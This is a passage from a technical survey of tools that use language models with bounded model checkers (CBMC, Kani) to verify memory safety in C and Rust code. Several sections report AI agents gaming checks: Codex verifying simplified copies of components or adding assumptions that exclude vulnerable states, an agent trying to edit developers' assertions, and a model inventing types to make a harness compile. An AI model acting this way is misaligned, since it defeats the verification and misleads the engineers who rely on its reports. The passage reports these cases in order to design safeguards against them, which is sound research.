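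The initial scope is the file that contains the function. AutoSOUP sets every unwinding bound to 1, lets each number passed to the function take any value, and makes each pointer refer to a valid object with arbitrary contents. Functions in other files get stand-ins whose return values follow the same rules. The language model writes this part and works out which headers, macros and settings the file needs to compile.

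If CBMC finishes within its time and memory budget, AutoSOUP adds the files that define the functions it had replaced with stand-ins and tries again. It stops when a larger scope would exceed the budget or when it reaches a set limit on widening. Stand-ins that return only valid pointers keep CBMC's formula small, but they can hide a bug that appears only when the real function returns an invalid one.

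To handle loops, AutoSOUP then has CBMC list the safety checks that no execution reaches, and the language model diagnoses the cause. The cause may be a low unwinding bound, a missing compile-time setting, or a stand-in that doesn't write through a pointer as the real function would. AutoSOUP keeps a repair only if CBMC then reaches the code it had missed and overall coverage doesn't fall.

On its own, this would miss the same string copies as the 2025 method. So for each loop that CBMC didn't unroll completely, the language model also assesses whether more iterations could violate a nearby memory check and, if so, estimates how many. For `process_record`, the right estimate is 11. In FreeRTOS's code for handling automatic network addresses, AutoSOUP reached eight loops, left six at the default bound and raised the bound for two. This takes much less solver time than setting a high bound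 for every loop. However, AutoSOUP validates only the bounds it raises, so this step won't catch the error if the language model wrongly leaves a loop at the default bound.

Many violations that CBMC reports at this point come from inputs that the real project never produces. For each violation, the language model works backwards from the counterexample to an assumption that would prevent it. In the record example, the bad write happens only when `i` is 10 or more. The loop lets `i` go up to `n`, so `n` must be below 10, and since `n` comes from `get_record_count`, the assumption is `ret < 10`. AutoSOUP accepts the assumption only if the violation disappears, the line stays reachable and the number of checks doesn't fall, so it rejects any assumption that rules out every execution.

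AutoSOUP now has the same stand-in that hid the bug, so it checks the assumption against the rest of the project. It looks up the real `get_record_count`, or the function's real callers if the assumption is about its inputs, and the language model assesses whether that code guarantees the assumption. If so, the assumption stays in the unit proof, where an engineer can inspect it. If real code can break the assumption, AutoSOUP reports a bug when this can cause the violation, and otherwise weakens the assumption.

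AutoSOUP found a bug in RIOT this way. CBMC reported that a `memcpy` call could write past the end of a buffer, and the language model inferred a limit on the input's length that would prevent this. AutoSOUP then traced the input back to `nanocoap_sock_post`, a public function that accepts a string from the application. No code between that function and the `memcpy` call checked the string's length.

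CBMC verified an average of 413 out of 580 safety checks per component after the loop stage, and 532 out of 539 after the assumptions were added. Those proofs depend on the assumptions being correct, and the weakest point is the check of the assumptions against callers. A language model does the reasoning for that check instead of a solver, and AutoSOUP's list of callers can miss calls made through function pointers.

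### Why the language model gets small tasks

A coding agent could also write the whole unit proof and revise it until it passes in CBMC, but passing is poor evidence that a unit proof is good. A wrong loop invariant usually makes a proof fail, while a wrong assumption about the environment can make it succeed by excluding executions that the proof should cover. An agent that aims for a clean result can therefore get one by adding such assumptions.

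In AutoSOUP, an ordinary program decides the order of the work and gives the language model one narrow task at a time. Other programs check each answer before it enters the unit proof. They can confirm that the harness compiles, calls the right function and still reaches the same code, but not that all of the model's judgements about the project are correct.

Amusuo and colleagues tested what this structure adds by giving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same goal and success criteria without telling it how to choose the scope, bounds or assumptions. It finished on 98% of 57 components, but only 32% of its unit proofs were structurally valid. Codex often failed to compile or verify the real component and wrote a simpler copy to check instead. Some of its other unit proofs had assumptions that excluded the vulnerable states.

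Giving an agent more freedom can work if it does not control the checks. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Luna writes complete harnesses for functions in curl, a data transfer tool, and libuv, an input/output library. Each stand-in for a real function starts by returning any value of the right type. Before the agent can restrict those values, CBMC checks the restriction against the real function with arbitrary arguments. When CBMC reports a violation, the agent runs the real code with the values from the counterexample to see whether the same assertion fails. A result without violations counts only if some execution reaches the end of the harness.

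In the worked example, the real function is supposed to turn a number into one between 0 and 10. CBMC's first counterexample has the stand-in return −67 for an input of 0, which the real function never does. The agent narrows the stand-in three times, until it allows a negative result only for −32,768, the smallest signed 16-bit number, whose positive counterpart doesn't fit into 16 bits. The real function returns −10 for that input, so the violation is real.

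The harnesses exposed all three historical bugs in the study. On the repaired code, CBMC proved one assertion safe and reached no verdict on the other two. Replaying the counterexamples prevented 11 false alarms. The agent tried to edit the developers' assertions and read the project's history, so the researchers blocked both. Three bugs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the replay doesn't show that a real caller can produce the failing input. But a solver checks the stand-ins, and that check is stronger evidence than a language model's reading of the code.

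### Results on 177 components

Amusuo and colleagues evaluated AutoSOUP on 177 functions from the same four operating systems. Of these, 57 had known vulnerabilities, 100 were other functions that process untrusted data, and 20 already had expert-written unit proofs in FreeRTOS. The paper's headline figure, 93% of components verified, covers only the 57 functions with known vulnerabilities at the smallest scope. Generation succeeded for 75% of the 84 other functions for which the paper gives results. "Verified" here means that AutoSOUP produced a valid unit proof and CBMC reached a result, not that the function is free of bugs, since all 57 contained one.

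The 57 functions contained 60 known vulnerabilities, which the researchers had reintroduced by reversing the fixes. The other baseline was Seeker, an existing memory-safety checker that fills in missing code with templates written by experts. The averages in the table cover only successful runs.

| | AutoSOUP, one file | AutoSOUP, adjacent files too | Codex alone | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities exposed, of 60 | 40 | 39 | 17 | 25 |
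| Structurally valid unit proofs | 93% | 89.5% | 31.6% | writes none |
| Average lines covered | 109 | 147 | 58 | not reported |
| Average time to generate | 2.2 hours | 6.1 hours | 10 minutes | not applicable |
| Average cost of the language model | $3.00 | $5.90 | $0.80 | not applicable |

With the smaller scope, AutoSOUP exposed 66.7% of the vulnerabilities, far more than either baseline. Seeker returned an error or timed out on 35 of the 57 components, partly because it unrolls every loop 20 times. The comparison with Codex may soon be out of date, because it depends on how well a particular language model works without guidance. AutoSOUP's results also depend on the language model. Generation succeeded for 78% of 37 components with the open-weight GLM-5 and for 49% with MiniMax M2.5.

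Of the 20 vulnerabilities that AutoSOUP missed with one file in scope, six may not be its errors. In those cases, it reached the vulnerable line and inferred the right assumption, but the project's callers or default settings already guaranteed that assumption. Excluding these six would raise the exposure rate to 74%. Compilation errors caused three misses, and too narrow a scope caused another three. The wider scope eliminated those last three, but AutoSOUP found one fewer vulnerability overall because more runs failed for other reasons, such as low loop bounds or running out of time or memory.

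CBMC itself caused four misses. Two involved structs, which group several fields in one object. CBMC reports an out-of-bounds write only when the write goes outside the whole object, so it misses an overflow from one field into the next. Better harness assumptions would not fix this. The other two misses depended on a custom memory-release function and on timers, neither of which CBMC handled.

AutoSOUP reported 63 potential violations with the smaller scope and 99 with the wider scope. The researchers reviewed some of these and confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities that an outsider could trigger. Maintainers had fixed five by the time of the paper and were still investigating the rest. The share of false alarms is unknown because the researchers did not review every report.

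For the FreeRTOS function `prvCheckOptions`, which reads options in network packets, AutoSOUP inferred the same minimum packet length as the experts had. It checked 107 lines, compared with 33 in the expert version, because it included two helper functions for which the experts had written separate unit proofs.

### From human-written code to generated code

People wrote the operating systems in these studies, including the code with the known vulnerabilities. The method also applies to generated code, because CBMC's analysis doesn't depend on who wrote a function. If a coding agent adds a packet parser to Zephyr, checking it still requires a scope, bounds and assumptions. The exposure rates are less certain to apply, because the 60 vulnerabilities are ones that people had already found and fixed, and language models may make a different mix of mistakes. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) includes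 generated systems code in its tests, using agents that also infer contracts.

A newly generated component may have no callers yet, so AutoSOUP may have nothing to check its assumptions against. The assumptions are still useful as a list of what future callers must guarantee, but somebody has to check them later. Existing tests can supply some of the missing information, and *HarnessLLM* (2026) uses them to build harnesses for Rust.

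Amusuo (2026), in *Systematic and Scalable Memory Safety Assurance for Embedded Software Systems*, proposes that coding agents call AutoSOUP after writing or changing code, revise the code using any counterexamples, and repeat until the checks pass, but he doesn't test this. Generating a unit proof for every edit would be slow, because each takes 45 minutes on average, even for the functions without known vulnerabilities. Rerunning an existing proof for those functions takes 18 seconds on average, so an agent could rerun the proof after each change and generate a new one only when the function's interface or surroundings change. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the unit proof freely, because it could easily make the check pass by weakening it.

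## Agents that infer contracts and check whole code bases

AutoSOUP starts from one function and builds a unit proof for it. If a language model wrote the whole code base, perhaps nobody knows which functions to start with or what each one needs from its callers. BMC-Agent, the tool described in *Agentic Model Checking*, infers a contract for every function in a project and uses CBMC to check the code against it. For Rust it uses Kani, which builds on CBMC.

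Two generated programs have served as test subjects for this kind of tool. VibeOS is a small operating system in C that runs on a Raspberry Pi and has a web browser. Kaan Şenol, a student, had Claude generate nearly all of the code in a few weeks, according to Tech Newsday's *Student builds a working operating system with AI* (2026). The other program is Claude's C Compiler (CCC), whose 100,000 lines of Rust were written by 16 agents in two weeks for just under $20,000, according to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. CCC can build Linux and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but Carlini warns that passing tests rarely mean the job is done.

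### Conditions that only the callers know

The following helper reads a 32-bit number from four bytes, and its caller adds up a buffer of such numbers:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] | p[1] << 8 | p[2] << 16 | (uint32_t)p[3] << 24;
}

uint32_t sum_words(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    uint32_t s = 0;
    while (len >= 4) { s += read_u32(buf); buf += 4; len -= 4; }
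    return s;
}
```

`read_u32` is safe only if four bytes are readable at `p`. This condition isn't written anywhere in the function, and the program works because the loop in `sum_words` happens to guarantee it. *Agentic Model Checking* reports that generated systems code consistently follows this pattern. People write C this way too, and `memcpy` doesn't check its arguments. But the documentation of `memcpy` lists its requirements, and a programmer who wrote an undocumented helper may remember its requirements. When a language model wrote both functions, the condition may exist only in the caller's loop, and an agent may later add a caller that violates it.

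Checking `read_u32` alone with arbitrary inputs would make it look broken, as would happen with any helper of this kind. Checking the whole program would find nothing, because the only caller passes valid arguments. A contract avoids both problems. Suppose the language model first guesses that `p` must not be null. CBMC refutes this with a counterexample in which `p` points to a one-byte object, so reading `p[1]` goes out of bounds. The refined precondition requires four readable bytes at `p`, and CBMC can then verify the function.

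Callers now have to establish that condition. `sum_words` does, provided that `buf` has `len` bytes, and this becomes part of its own precondition. A caller that passes on a network packet without checking its length fails the check, so the bug shows up in that caller. If outside code can call `read_u32`, it may still be worth adding the missing check there, even though no current caller triggers the bug.

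### From a contract to a bug report

BMC-Agent infers contracts from the top of the call graph downwards, starting with functions that have no callers, so the language model can infer what a function should do from how its callers use it. The model writes each contract in a small formal language, and a parser rejects malformed ones. By default, the model writes each contract twice, once from a prompt about the callers' intent and once from a prompt about the implementation, and BMC-Agent flags disagreements for a person to review. It can also add a functional postcondition, for example that decoding an encoded value returns the original.

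*ConVer* (2026) also works downwards, but starts from a single property of the whole system. The language model writes only the contracts needed for that property, and ESBMC checks both the functions and the system property. This requires less guessing, but someone has to supply the property.

BMC-Agent's language model then chooses which optional checks to run on each function, such as the check for unsigned overflow. CBMC doesn't normally report unsigned overflow because C defines unsigned arithmetic to wrap around, but a wrapped number in a size calculation is usually a bug. In a Realtek network driver for Linux, turning this check on exposed a bounds test that a large offset could bypass by wrapping past 2³². A user with network-administration rights could use this bug to read and write hardware registers at arbitrary offsets.

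The unwinding bound is 4 by default and the time limit 120 seconds per function. BMC-Agent replaces each callee with a stand-in that returns any value its postcondition allows, so the formula grows with one function and not with the program. If CBMC finds no violation, the function counts as verified within the bound and relative to its contract. A counterexample goes through several more steps:

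| Step | What carries it out | What rests on a language model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Infer contracts | Language model, with a parser for the syntax | What the function should require and ensure |
| Choose optional checks | Language model | Which kinds of error the solver looks for |
| Solve with stand-ins for callees | CBMC or Kani | Nothing further, but the answer depends on the contracts |
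| Reachability: trace the inputs back through callers | Language model and solver | Whether a caller or an outsider can supply these values |
| Feasibility: solve again with the real callees | CBMC or Kani | Nothing further |
| Replay: compile and run the failing case | GCC and the host computer | Little, but the test may set up a state that never arises |
| Realism audit | Fixed patterns, then a language model | Whether the failure could happen in a deployed system |
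| Refine the contract and repeat | Language model, with a guard that can reject the change | Which assumption to add |

In BMC-Agent, a solver makes the final decision on whether the code can violate a contract, but for most counterexamples, a language model makes the final decision on whether they are realistic. The paper's summary of the design, "agents propose, solvers verify", is therefore only partly true. If the model wrongly dismisses a counterexample, BMC-Agent leaves a real bug out of its results, and no solver checks the dismissal. The project's documentation, agentic-prover's *AProver*, says that such findings are downgraded and kept, so a person can still review them.

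### Refinements that hide bugs

Like the assumptions in a unit proof, a refinement can define a real bug away. To be safe, it has to meet these conditions:

- A tighter precondition must hold at every real call, including calls from outside the project.
- A stronger postcondition for a callee must hold for every result that its real code can return.
- The assumptions must still leave some execution to check.

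BMC-Agent's guard enforces the first two only approximately. It rejects preconditions that exclude legitimate behaviour by callers, and callee contracts that conflict with the implementation. But it covers only the callers in the code base, and the solver checks these only up to the unwinding bound. For a public function, the guard must rely on a judgement about what outside callers might pass. The documentation also lists tests of contract quality, including consistency, but these are off by default.

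The paper gives an example of how easily this can go wrong. VibeOS's `calloc` multiplies a count by an element size, allocates that many bytes and sets each one to zero in a loop. If the product is too large for the integer type, it wraps round and the allocation is too small. CBMC first reported only that the loop could run more than four times. BMC-Agent treated this as an artefact of the bound and tightened the precondition to exclude it. But any precondition that keeps the loop within four iterations limits `calloc` to about four bytes. A clean result under this contract would have been nearly worthless, because real programs allocate more than that.

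CBMC instead returned a second counterexample, with a count of 2⁶³ and a size of 0. Their product is 0 without any overflow, although the paper says it wrapped. The replay crashed because the test used the empty allocation as an array of 2⁶³ elements, and the audit then rated the finding realistic. `calloc` does have the overflow bug, since 2³² elements of 2³² bytes each would wrap the product to 0, and someone had reported it independently on VibeOS's issue tracker. But the tool's counterexample didn't trigger that bug, so a crash in replay isn't always good evidence that a counterexample is valid.

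Translating a contract into the solver's language can also weaken it. In the documentation, the clause for a valid range of memory becomes a test that the pointer isn't null and the range's limits are in order. If BMC-Agent checks callers this way, a one-byte buffer would satisfy `read_u32`'s precondition. CBMC's built-in predicate for readable memory would catch the short buffer. A plain-English clause that matches no known pattern becomes a comment, which the solver ignores.

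An overly permissive contract is worse in one respect, because it produces no counterexample and so leaves nothing to audit. The paper calls this the main way BMC-Agent misses bugs. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) points out that a case study in which everything verifies looks the same as one that checks nothing. It therefore deliberately changes one thing in each case study and requires the check to fail, which exposed two defects in the study's own work. It would be sensible to require the same test for inferred contracts, and BMC-Agent has a version of it among the quality tests that are off by default.

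### What BMC-Agent found in VibeOS

BMC-Agent analysed 675 functions in 37 modules of VibeOS and reported 34 confirmed bugs. It reproduced 16 of them as crashes on an ordinary computer. It traced the inputs for another 14 back to a function with no callers. The last four are supported by CBMC's result, without a full trace.

After solving, deduplication and the realism audit removed most of BMC-Agent's candidates. Deduplication left 145 counterexamples. The audit accepted 34, rejected 85 and marked 26 as uncertain, which were excluded from the bug count. Without the audit, a developer would have had to read more than four reports for each accepted one. Most rejected reports involved hardware stand-ins, uninitialised global data or impossible inputs.

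The accepted bugs vary a lot between runs, though. The documentation lists 13 confirmed bugs from another run over the same 675 functions, and only four of the functions named there are also in the list of 34. The runs probably used different settings, so this isn't a measure of chance variation. But the difference suggests that a single run misses many bugs, that the audit accepts some findings that aren't bugs, or both.

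Some of the 34 cases on the list are debatable. Nine involve a null pointer, including one in `net_get_mac`, which copies a six-byte network address into a buffer that the caller provides. The function has no callers in the code base, so BMC-Agent assumed that someone could pass null, and the replay crashed. By that standard, `memcpy` would also be defective. Moreover, a null check would not catch a pointer to a buffer that is too short.

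Sixteen of the 34, including two of the null-pointer cases, are in `stb_truetype`, a third-party font library that VibeOS includes. Because people wrote that library, these cases are little evidence of how well Claude writes C. Several of them let a crafted font file cause reads outside the file's data, which is a serious problem for an operating system that loads such fonts.

One of the clearer findings is in `wsod_draw_line`, which subtracts 40 from the screen width. On a very narrow screen, the unsigned result wraps round and a loop runs about four billion times. The researchers also replayed six findings on VibeOS itself. Where they could observe the effect, simple fixes changed the behaviour as expected.

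### FM-Agent and reasoning without a solver

*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) also infers contracts from callers, but writes them in ordinary English and has a language model do nearly all the reasoning. Its main example is a function in CCC that recognises C keywords. To save time, the function first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters. Those letters don't include "n", so CCC rejects valid programs that use the keyword `nullptr`. When Claude Code wrote a contract from the function's own code, it copied the mistake by describing the 16 letters as a rule. The contract based on the callers required the function to recognise all C keywords, which the code fails to do.

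If several callers use a function, FM-Agent combines what they expect. With preconditions P₁ to Pₙ and postconditions Q₁ to Qₙ, the basic rule is

P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ and Q = Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ

The function has to accept whatever any caller passes, and its result has to meet every caller's expectations at once. Taken literally, this can be impossible. If one caller passes only positive numbers to a sign function and expects 1, while another passes only negative numbers and expects −1, the function would have to return both values at once. A precise version would require each Qᵢ only when Pᵢ held. In practice a language model merges the English statements and can rephrase them to avoid such conflicts, but nothing guarantees that it will.

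FM-Agent then works through each function in small blocks, using the language model to infer what holds after each one. It reports a possible bug if the final condition doesn't imply the postcondition. Ding and colleagues justify this with a test in which Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small Rust functions in 438 of 444 cases. But predicting one output is easier than reasoning about all inputs, and they say that FM-Agent is not sound.

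To remove false alarms, FM-Agent tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers the suspected bug from the program's normal entry point. For CCC, it can compile the same test with GCC, and a difference in the results is strong evidence of a bug. VibeOS has no such reference, so FM-Agent compares the behaviour with the contract it inferred, and if that contract is wrong, the test could confirm a false alarm.

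FM-Agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked four generated systems with 8,549 functions in about two days and reported 522 new bugs. Of these, 339 were in CCC, including 111 cases of incorrect code generation and 14 in which the compiler crashed or hung. A simpler version, which inferred contracts from the implementation and had the language model judge directly whether the code met them, found only 57 bugs in CCC. Ding and colleagues changed both the contract inference and the checking method at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using callers to infer contracts and how much from step-by-step reasoning.

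FM-Agent found 23 bugs in VibeOS, and BMC-Agent found 34. The evaluations covered different numbers of functions and confirmed bugs in different ways, so these totals don't show which tool is better, but the tools did find different kinds of bug. BMC-Agent mostly found invalid memory accesses and arithmetic errors, for which a solver can search all values within the bound. Only four of FM-Agent's bugs corrupted memory or overflowed the stack, while twelve were missing or incorrect logic. For example, `net_ping` always fails if the timeout is below 10 milliseconds, because an integer division rounds the number of loop iterations down to zero. This involves no undefined operation, so CBMC's built-in checks would miss it. BMC-Agent could find it only with a contract that requires a ping to wait for a reply.

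Running both tools therefore makes more sense than choosing one. *Code-Augur* (2026) takes a middle course. An agent writes down conditions that the code appears to rely on, and a fuzzer, which runs the code on many generated inputs, tries to break them. Surviving this testing does not prove that a condition always holds.

### CCC and established C projects

BMC-Agent confirmed 25 bugs in CCC, far fewer than FM-Agent's 339. It found fewer because Rust already prevents many of the memory errors that a solver finds in C, and because most compiler bugs produce a wrong program without crashing the compiler. Finding those bugs requires a specification of the correct program, which BMC-Agent's functional contracts can sometimes supply. One contract exposed a bug in `align_up`, which should round a number up to a multiple of another but silently returned a wrong result when the calculation overflowed.

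The other 24 bugs were possible panics, mostly in public helpers that read or write bytes. Existing callers kept many of these helpers safe, as in the `read_u32` example. Whether such a helper counts as a bug depends on who might call it next, so the bug total can change a lot without any change in the code.

The paper also covers five established C projects that fuzzers had already tested heavily. BMC-Agent found two cases of undefined pointer arithmetic in jq, a tool for processing JSON data, and the researchers filed both as security advisories. It confirmed no bugs in the parts of OpenSSL, libcurl, libxml2 and protobuf that it checked. In one libxml2 file, CBMC returned 127 counterexamples and the later steps dismissed all of them. If every dismissal was right, this spares developers a lot of reading. Many functions remained unverified, as BMC-Agent verified 15 of 24 functions in OpenSSL's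 code for the ASN.1 data format and only 8 of 20 parsing functions in one curl file.

The bug in the Realtek driver brings the total to 62 confirmed bugs. The paper does not compare its method with CBMC on its own or test the effect of removing one step at a time, and leaves both to future work. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of these bugs CBMC would have found without the inferred contracts.

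## Checking Rust code with Kani

Most of the 25 bugs that BMC-Agent confirmed in Claude's C Compiler were possible panics. Besides panics, the unsafe operations and functional correctness of Rust code still need checking once it compiles.

Inside an `unsafe` block, a programmer can follow a raw pointer, which is a plain memory address, or call a function that is itself marked unsafe. The compiler still applies its usual type and borrowing rules there, but it doesn't check that the address is valid. Programs with no unsafe code of their own still depend on it through Rust's standard library. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 safe functions that use unsafe code internally.

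Rust code can panic even if none of it is unsafe. A Rust translation of the `percent` function could still overflow at `part * 100`. Rust defines the result, so this isn't undefined behaviour. With the default settings, a debug build panics and a release build wraps round and returns −99%. An out-of-range index panics in both. Panicking is better than silently overwriting memory, but an attacker who can trigger a panic may be able to crash a server. The compiler also can't determine whether `percent` should return 66 or 67 for 2 out of 3.

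### From Rust to CBMC

Kani uses the ordinary Rust compiler to translate the program into MIR, the compiler's mid-level intermediate representation, a simplified form of the program with all types worked out. It then produces input for CBMC instead of machine code, and CBMC unrolls the loops and builds a formula as it does for C. Delmas and colleagues chose MIR because it keeps facts that lower-level representations discard, such as that a `bool` must be 0 or 1. By this stage, the compiler has replaced each generic function with a separate copy for every type the program uses it with, so Kani checks only those copies, not the function for all possible types.

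The following table is based on the documentation page Kani's *Soundness*:

| Kind of error | Does Kani check for it? |
|---|---|
| Integer overflow, division by zero, invalid shift distances | By default |
| Null, dangling, misaligned and out-of-bounds pointers | By default |
| Out-of-range array and slice indexes | By default |
| Failed assertions, `unwrap()` on a missing value and other panics | By default |
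| Conversion of infinity or "not a number" to an integer | By default |
| Memory that the program never frees | By default |
| Values that are invalid for their type, such as a `bool` holding 2 | Optional |
| Reads of uninitialised memory through pointers | Optional |
| Data races between threads | No |
| Violations of Rust's pointer-aliasing rules | No |

Rust's aliasing rules limit which pointers may access a value while a reference to it is in use, and the compiler may assume the program obeys them when it optimises. Safe code can't break these rules, but unsafe code can, and Delmas and colleagues call such violations the main class of undefined behaviour in unsafe Rust. Miri, an interpreter that checks a Rust program as it runs, can detect violations, but only for the inputs it runs. According to Kani's *Undefined Behaviour* page, all of its results assume the program has no undefined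 behaviour, so a function can pass every check and still misbehave because of an aliasing error.

*RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of known Rust vulnerabilities, includes an out-of-bounds write in the library `sized-chunks` that Kani found with a two-line harness. Kani still reported a failure after the fix, but the only check that failed was an assertion the fix had added. The fix had turned memory corruption into a panic, which is much less serious, so the severity of a Kani failure depends on which check failed.

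### The greatest common divisor

The function below comes from Firecracker, Amazon's program for running small virtual machines. Delmas and colleagues use it to show where unrolling stops being practical. In a slightly shortened form, the function and its harness are:

```rust
fn gcd(x: u64, y: u64) -> u64 {
    let (mut a, mut b) = (x, y);
    while b != 0 {
        (a, b) = (b, a % b);
    }
    a
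}

#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(94)]
fn result_divides_both() {
    let (x, y): (u64, u64) = (kani::any(), kani::any());
    kani::assume(x != 0 && y != 0);
    let result = gcd(x, y);
    assert!(result > 0);
    assert!(x % result == 0 && y % result == 0);
}
```

`kani::any()` returns an arbitrary value, like `nondet_int()` in a CBMC harness. For 64-bit inputs the loop runs at most 93 times, so an unwinding bound of 94 would give a full proof. But each unwound copy of the loop body computes a 64-bit remainder, which takes a large formula to express, so the check ran for an hour without finishing.

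A loop invariant avoids the 94 copies. Here it has two parts:

- a > 0
- for every d ≥ 1, d divides both x and y exactly when d divides both a and b

Both parts hold at the start, when a = x and b = y. Each iteration replaces a with b, and b with the remainder of a divided by b. That remainder is a minus some multiple of b, so any number that divides a and b also divides the remainder, and any number that divides b and the remainder also divides a. The common divisors therefore stay the same. When the loop ends, b is 0. Every number divides 0, so the common divisors of x and y are the divisors of a, and the greatest of these is a.

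With the invariant, the solver needs only two copies of the loop body, whatever the size of the inputs, so all 202 checks passed in 0.54 seconds. The programmer also names b as a quantity that decreases in every iteration, which proves that the loop ends.

The postcondition was only that the result is positive, because the solver couldn't prove the stronger property, that the result divides x and y. That proof requires applying the statement about every d to the case where d is the result, a step the solver couldn't find by itself. Proving that the result is positive doesn't require the statement about divisors. The loop body runs only while b isn't 0, and each iteration sets a to the old b, so a stays positive.

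The published invariant also has a gap, because it covers d only up to the current value of a. When x = y = 2, the state a = 1, b = 2 satisfies the invariant, but the next state, a = 2, b = 1, does not, because 2 divides both inputs but not 1. The real program never reaches the first state, but the inductive check should still fail on it. Either the published code differs from the code that ran, or Kani or its solver failed to report the error.

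### Contracts and verified stand-ins

Programmers write Kani contracts as Rust expressions above the function, with `requires` for the precondition and `ensures` for the postcondition. Once Kani has verified the contract, a harness for a caller can replace the function with a verified stand-in, much as BMC-Agent does with callees.

In Firecracker, the code that sets up a rate limiter calls `gcd`. Checking this code with the stand-in for `gcd` took seconds instead of hours. But a weak contract limits what Kani can prove about callers. The contract for `gcd` requires only a positive result, so the stand-in may return 5 for the inputs 4 and 6. With this contract, Kani can prove that the caller never divides by zero, but not that it simplifies a ratio correctly.

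Programmers can also write stand-ins by hand, for example to replace a call that reads the system clock with one that returns an arbitrary time. Kani doesn't compare a stand-in with the function it replaces, so a wrong one can hide a bug, as in the unit proofs for C.

Arbitrary inputs cause another difficulty in Rust because a type can have two kinds of invariant. A validity invariant must always hold, and the compiler relies on it. For example, a `bool` is always 0 or 1. A safety invariant is a condition that the library's code maintains but the type system doesn't enforce. For example, the standard library's `Duration` type stores seconds and nanoseconds, and the nanoseconds must stay below one billion.

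`kani::any()` produces values that satisfy validity invariants but may violate safety invariants, such as a `Duration` whose nanoseconds field is two billion. Kani may then report a failure that no correct caller could cause. The programmer can exclude such values by adding the safety invariant to the precondition. Kani doesn't automatically check that the library's own unsafe code maintains the invariant, so that needs a separate proof.

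### Bugs in established projects

Delmas and colleagues report eleven bugs in four Rust projects that "testing and fuzzing missed", a description that is only loosely true of the group. By their own account, fuzzing had missed three of the bugs and found another in under a minute. For the six in the time library Hifitime, they mention tests but not fuzzing.

The best evidence for Kani comes from s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the QUIC network protocol. One function calculates how much data fits into a packet, which is tricky because the field that stores the length also grows at certain lengths. A fuzzer ran the code 16.8 million times over more than ten minutes without a failure, but Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds, close to the point where the field grows from one byte to two.

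In Firecracker, a rounding error let a virtual machine exceed its input/output limit by up to 0.01%. The bug depended on sub-millisecond timing, which tests can't control. The Kani harness replaced the clock with a stand-in that could return any sequence of times that never went backwards, so the solver could search the timings too.

Contracts let Kani find a bug in Hifitime, whose earlier harnesses checked only for panics. The new contracts stated what the functions should compute, and Kani found that `total_nanoseconds` subtracted where it should have added for long negative durations. One of the existing tests had the wrong expected value. The contract was correct because it was based on the type's documented meaning rather than the function's output.

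### Autoharness and the standard library

Kani's Autoharness tool writes harnesses without a language model. Each harness calls one function with an arbitrary value for every argument. If the function has a contract, the harness checks that too.

Kani's largest use is a public contest to verify Rust's standard library, which began in November 2024. Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in 16 months, and Autoharness then generated 16,748. The project runs over 16,000 harnesses for every code change, in about 69 minutes. Delmas and colleagues state that it verifies that many, but Cook and colleagues report that 11,970 passed and 4,778 failed. Cook and colleagues attribute the failures to timeouts, unsupported features and missing descriptions of low-level operations, and they class some others as functions that need a contract.

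Autoharness skipped a further 17,207 functions. More than half of these were generic, and it can't choose types for them. For many others, it couldn't create arbitrary arguments, especially raw pointers and references.

The functions that passed don't all provide the same evidence:

| Functions that passed with Autoharness | Number | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with no unsafe code of their own | 10,194 | None of the errors checked, for any valid input, including in functions they call |
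| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 970 | The same, with the function's own unsafe code covered |
| Unsafe, with a contract | 184 | None of the errors checked when callers meet the precondition |
| Unsafe, without a contract | 622 | Unclear |

The last group is odd because programmers normally mark a function unsafe when some arguments make it dangerous, yet these functions passed with arbitrary arguments. Some may be harmless, and others may be dangerous in ways Kani doesn't check, such as aliasing. Cook and colleagues therefore treat them as candidates for human review. Counting the handwritten harnesses, Kani has verified 989 of the library's about 34,000 functions against contracts.

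The campaign found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it led to fixes for wrong safety comments, missing `unsafe` labels and inaccurate documentation of panics. Years of testing had probably removed most of the errors that Kani can find, so this result is weak evidence about newly generated code.

### Turning tests into harnesses

Autoharness calls each function in isolation, but many functions make sense only after other calls have set up their inputs. *HarnessLLM* takes these sequences of calls from a project's tests. A language model splits each test into separate scenarios, removes the assertions and turns the constants into parameters. The tool runs the new version with the original constants and checks that it calls the same functions as the test.

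The tool then needs arbitrary values for the parameters. Kani can supply them for integers and other simple types. For more complex types, the tool looks for public constructors, the functions that outside code would use to create such a value, and repeats the search for the constructors' arguments. It gives the language model the resulting steps in order. Inputs built this way are less likely to break a safety invariant than those from `kani::any()`, but they can miss states that a value reaches only after further operations.

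If the harness doesn't compile, the language model gets the error message and tries again. After several failures, it may invent a type to satisfy the compiler. Kani would then check the invented code instead of the project's. The tool therefore compares the harness with the project and rejects any redefinition of the project's types.

One of the tests converted a fixed array of bytes to text in `pdf-rs`, a library for PDF files. The function reads two bytes at a time:

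```rust
data.chunks(2).map(|w| u16::from_be_bytes([w[0], w[1]]))
```

The harness replaced the fixed array with up to nine arbitrary bytes. If the number of bytes is odd, the last chunk has only one byte, so `w[1]` is out of range. The original test passed because its array had an even length.

Using GPT-4.1, the tool took 294 scenarios from 494 tests in nine libraries and produced a harness that compiled for each, at an average cost of $0.03. Autoharness's success rate was 41%. The gap may be smaller now, because the version of Autoharness that Cook and colleagues describe can create arbitrary values for many user-defined types. Compiling is only the first step, and the results don't show how many of the 294 checks Kani finished.

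The harnesses exposed six bugs, all in `pdf-rs`, whose developers have fixed five. *HarnessLLM* calls them memory-safety bugs, but the one above is a panic because Rust stops the program before it reads past the end of the chunk.

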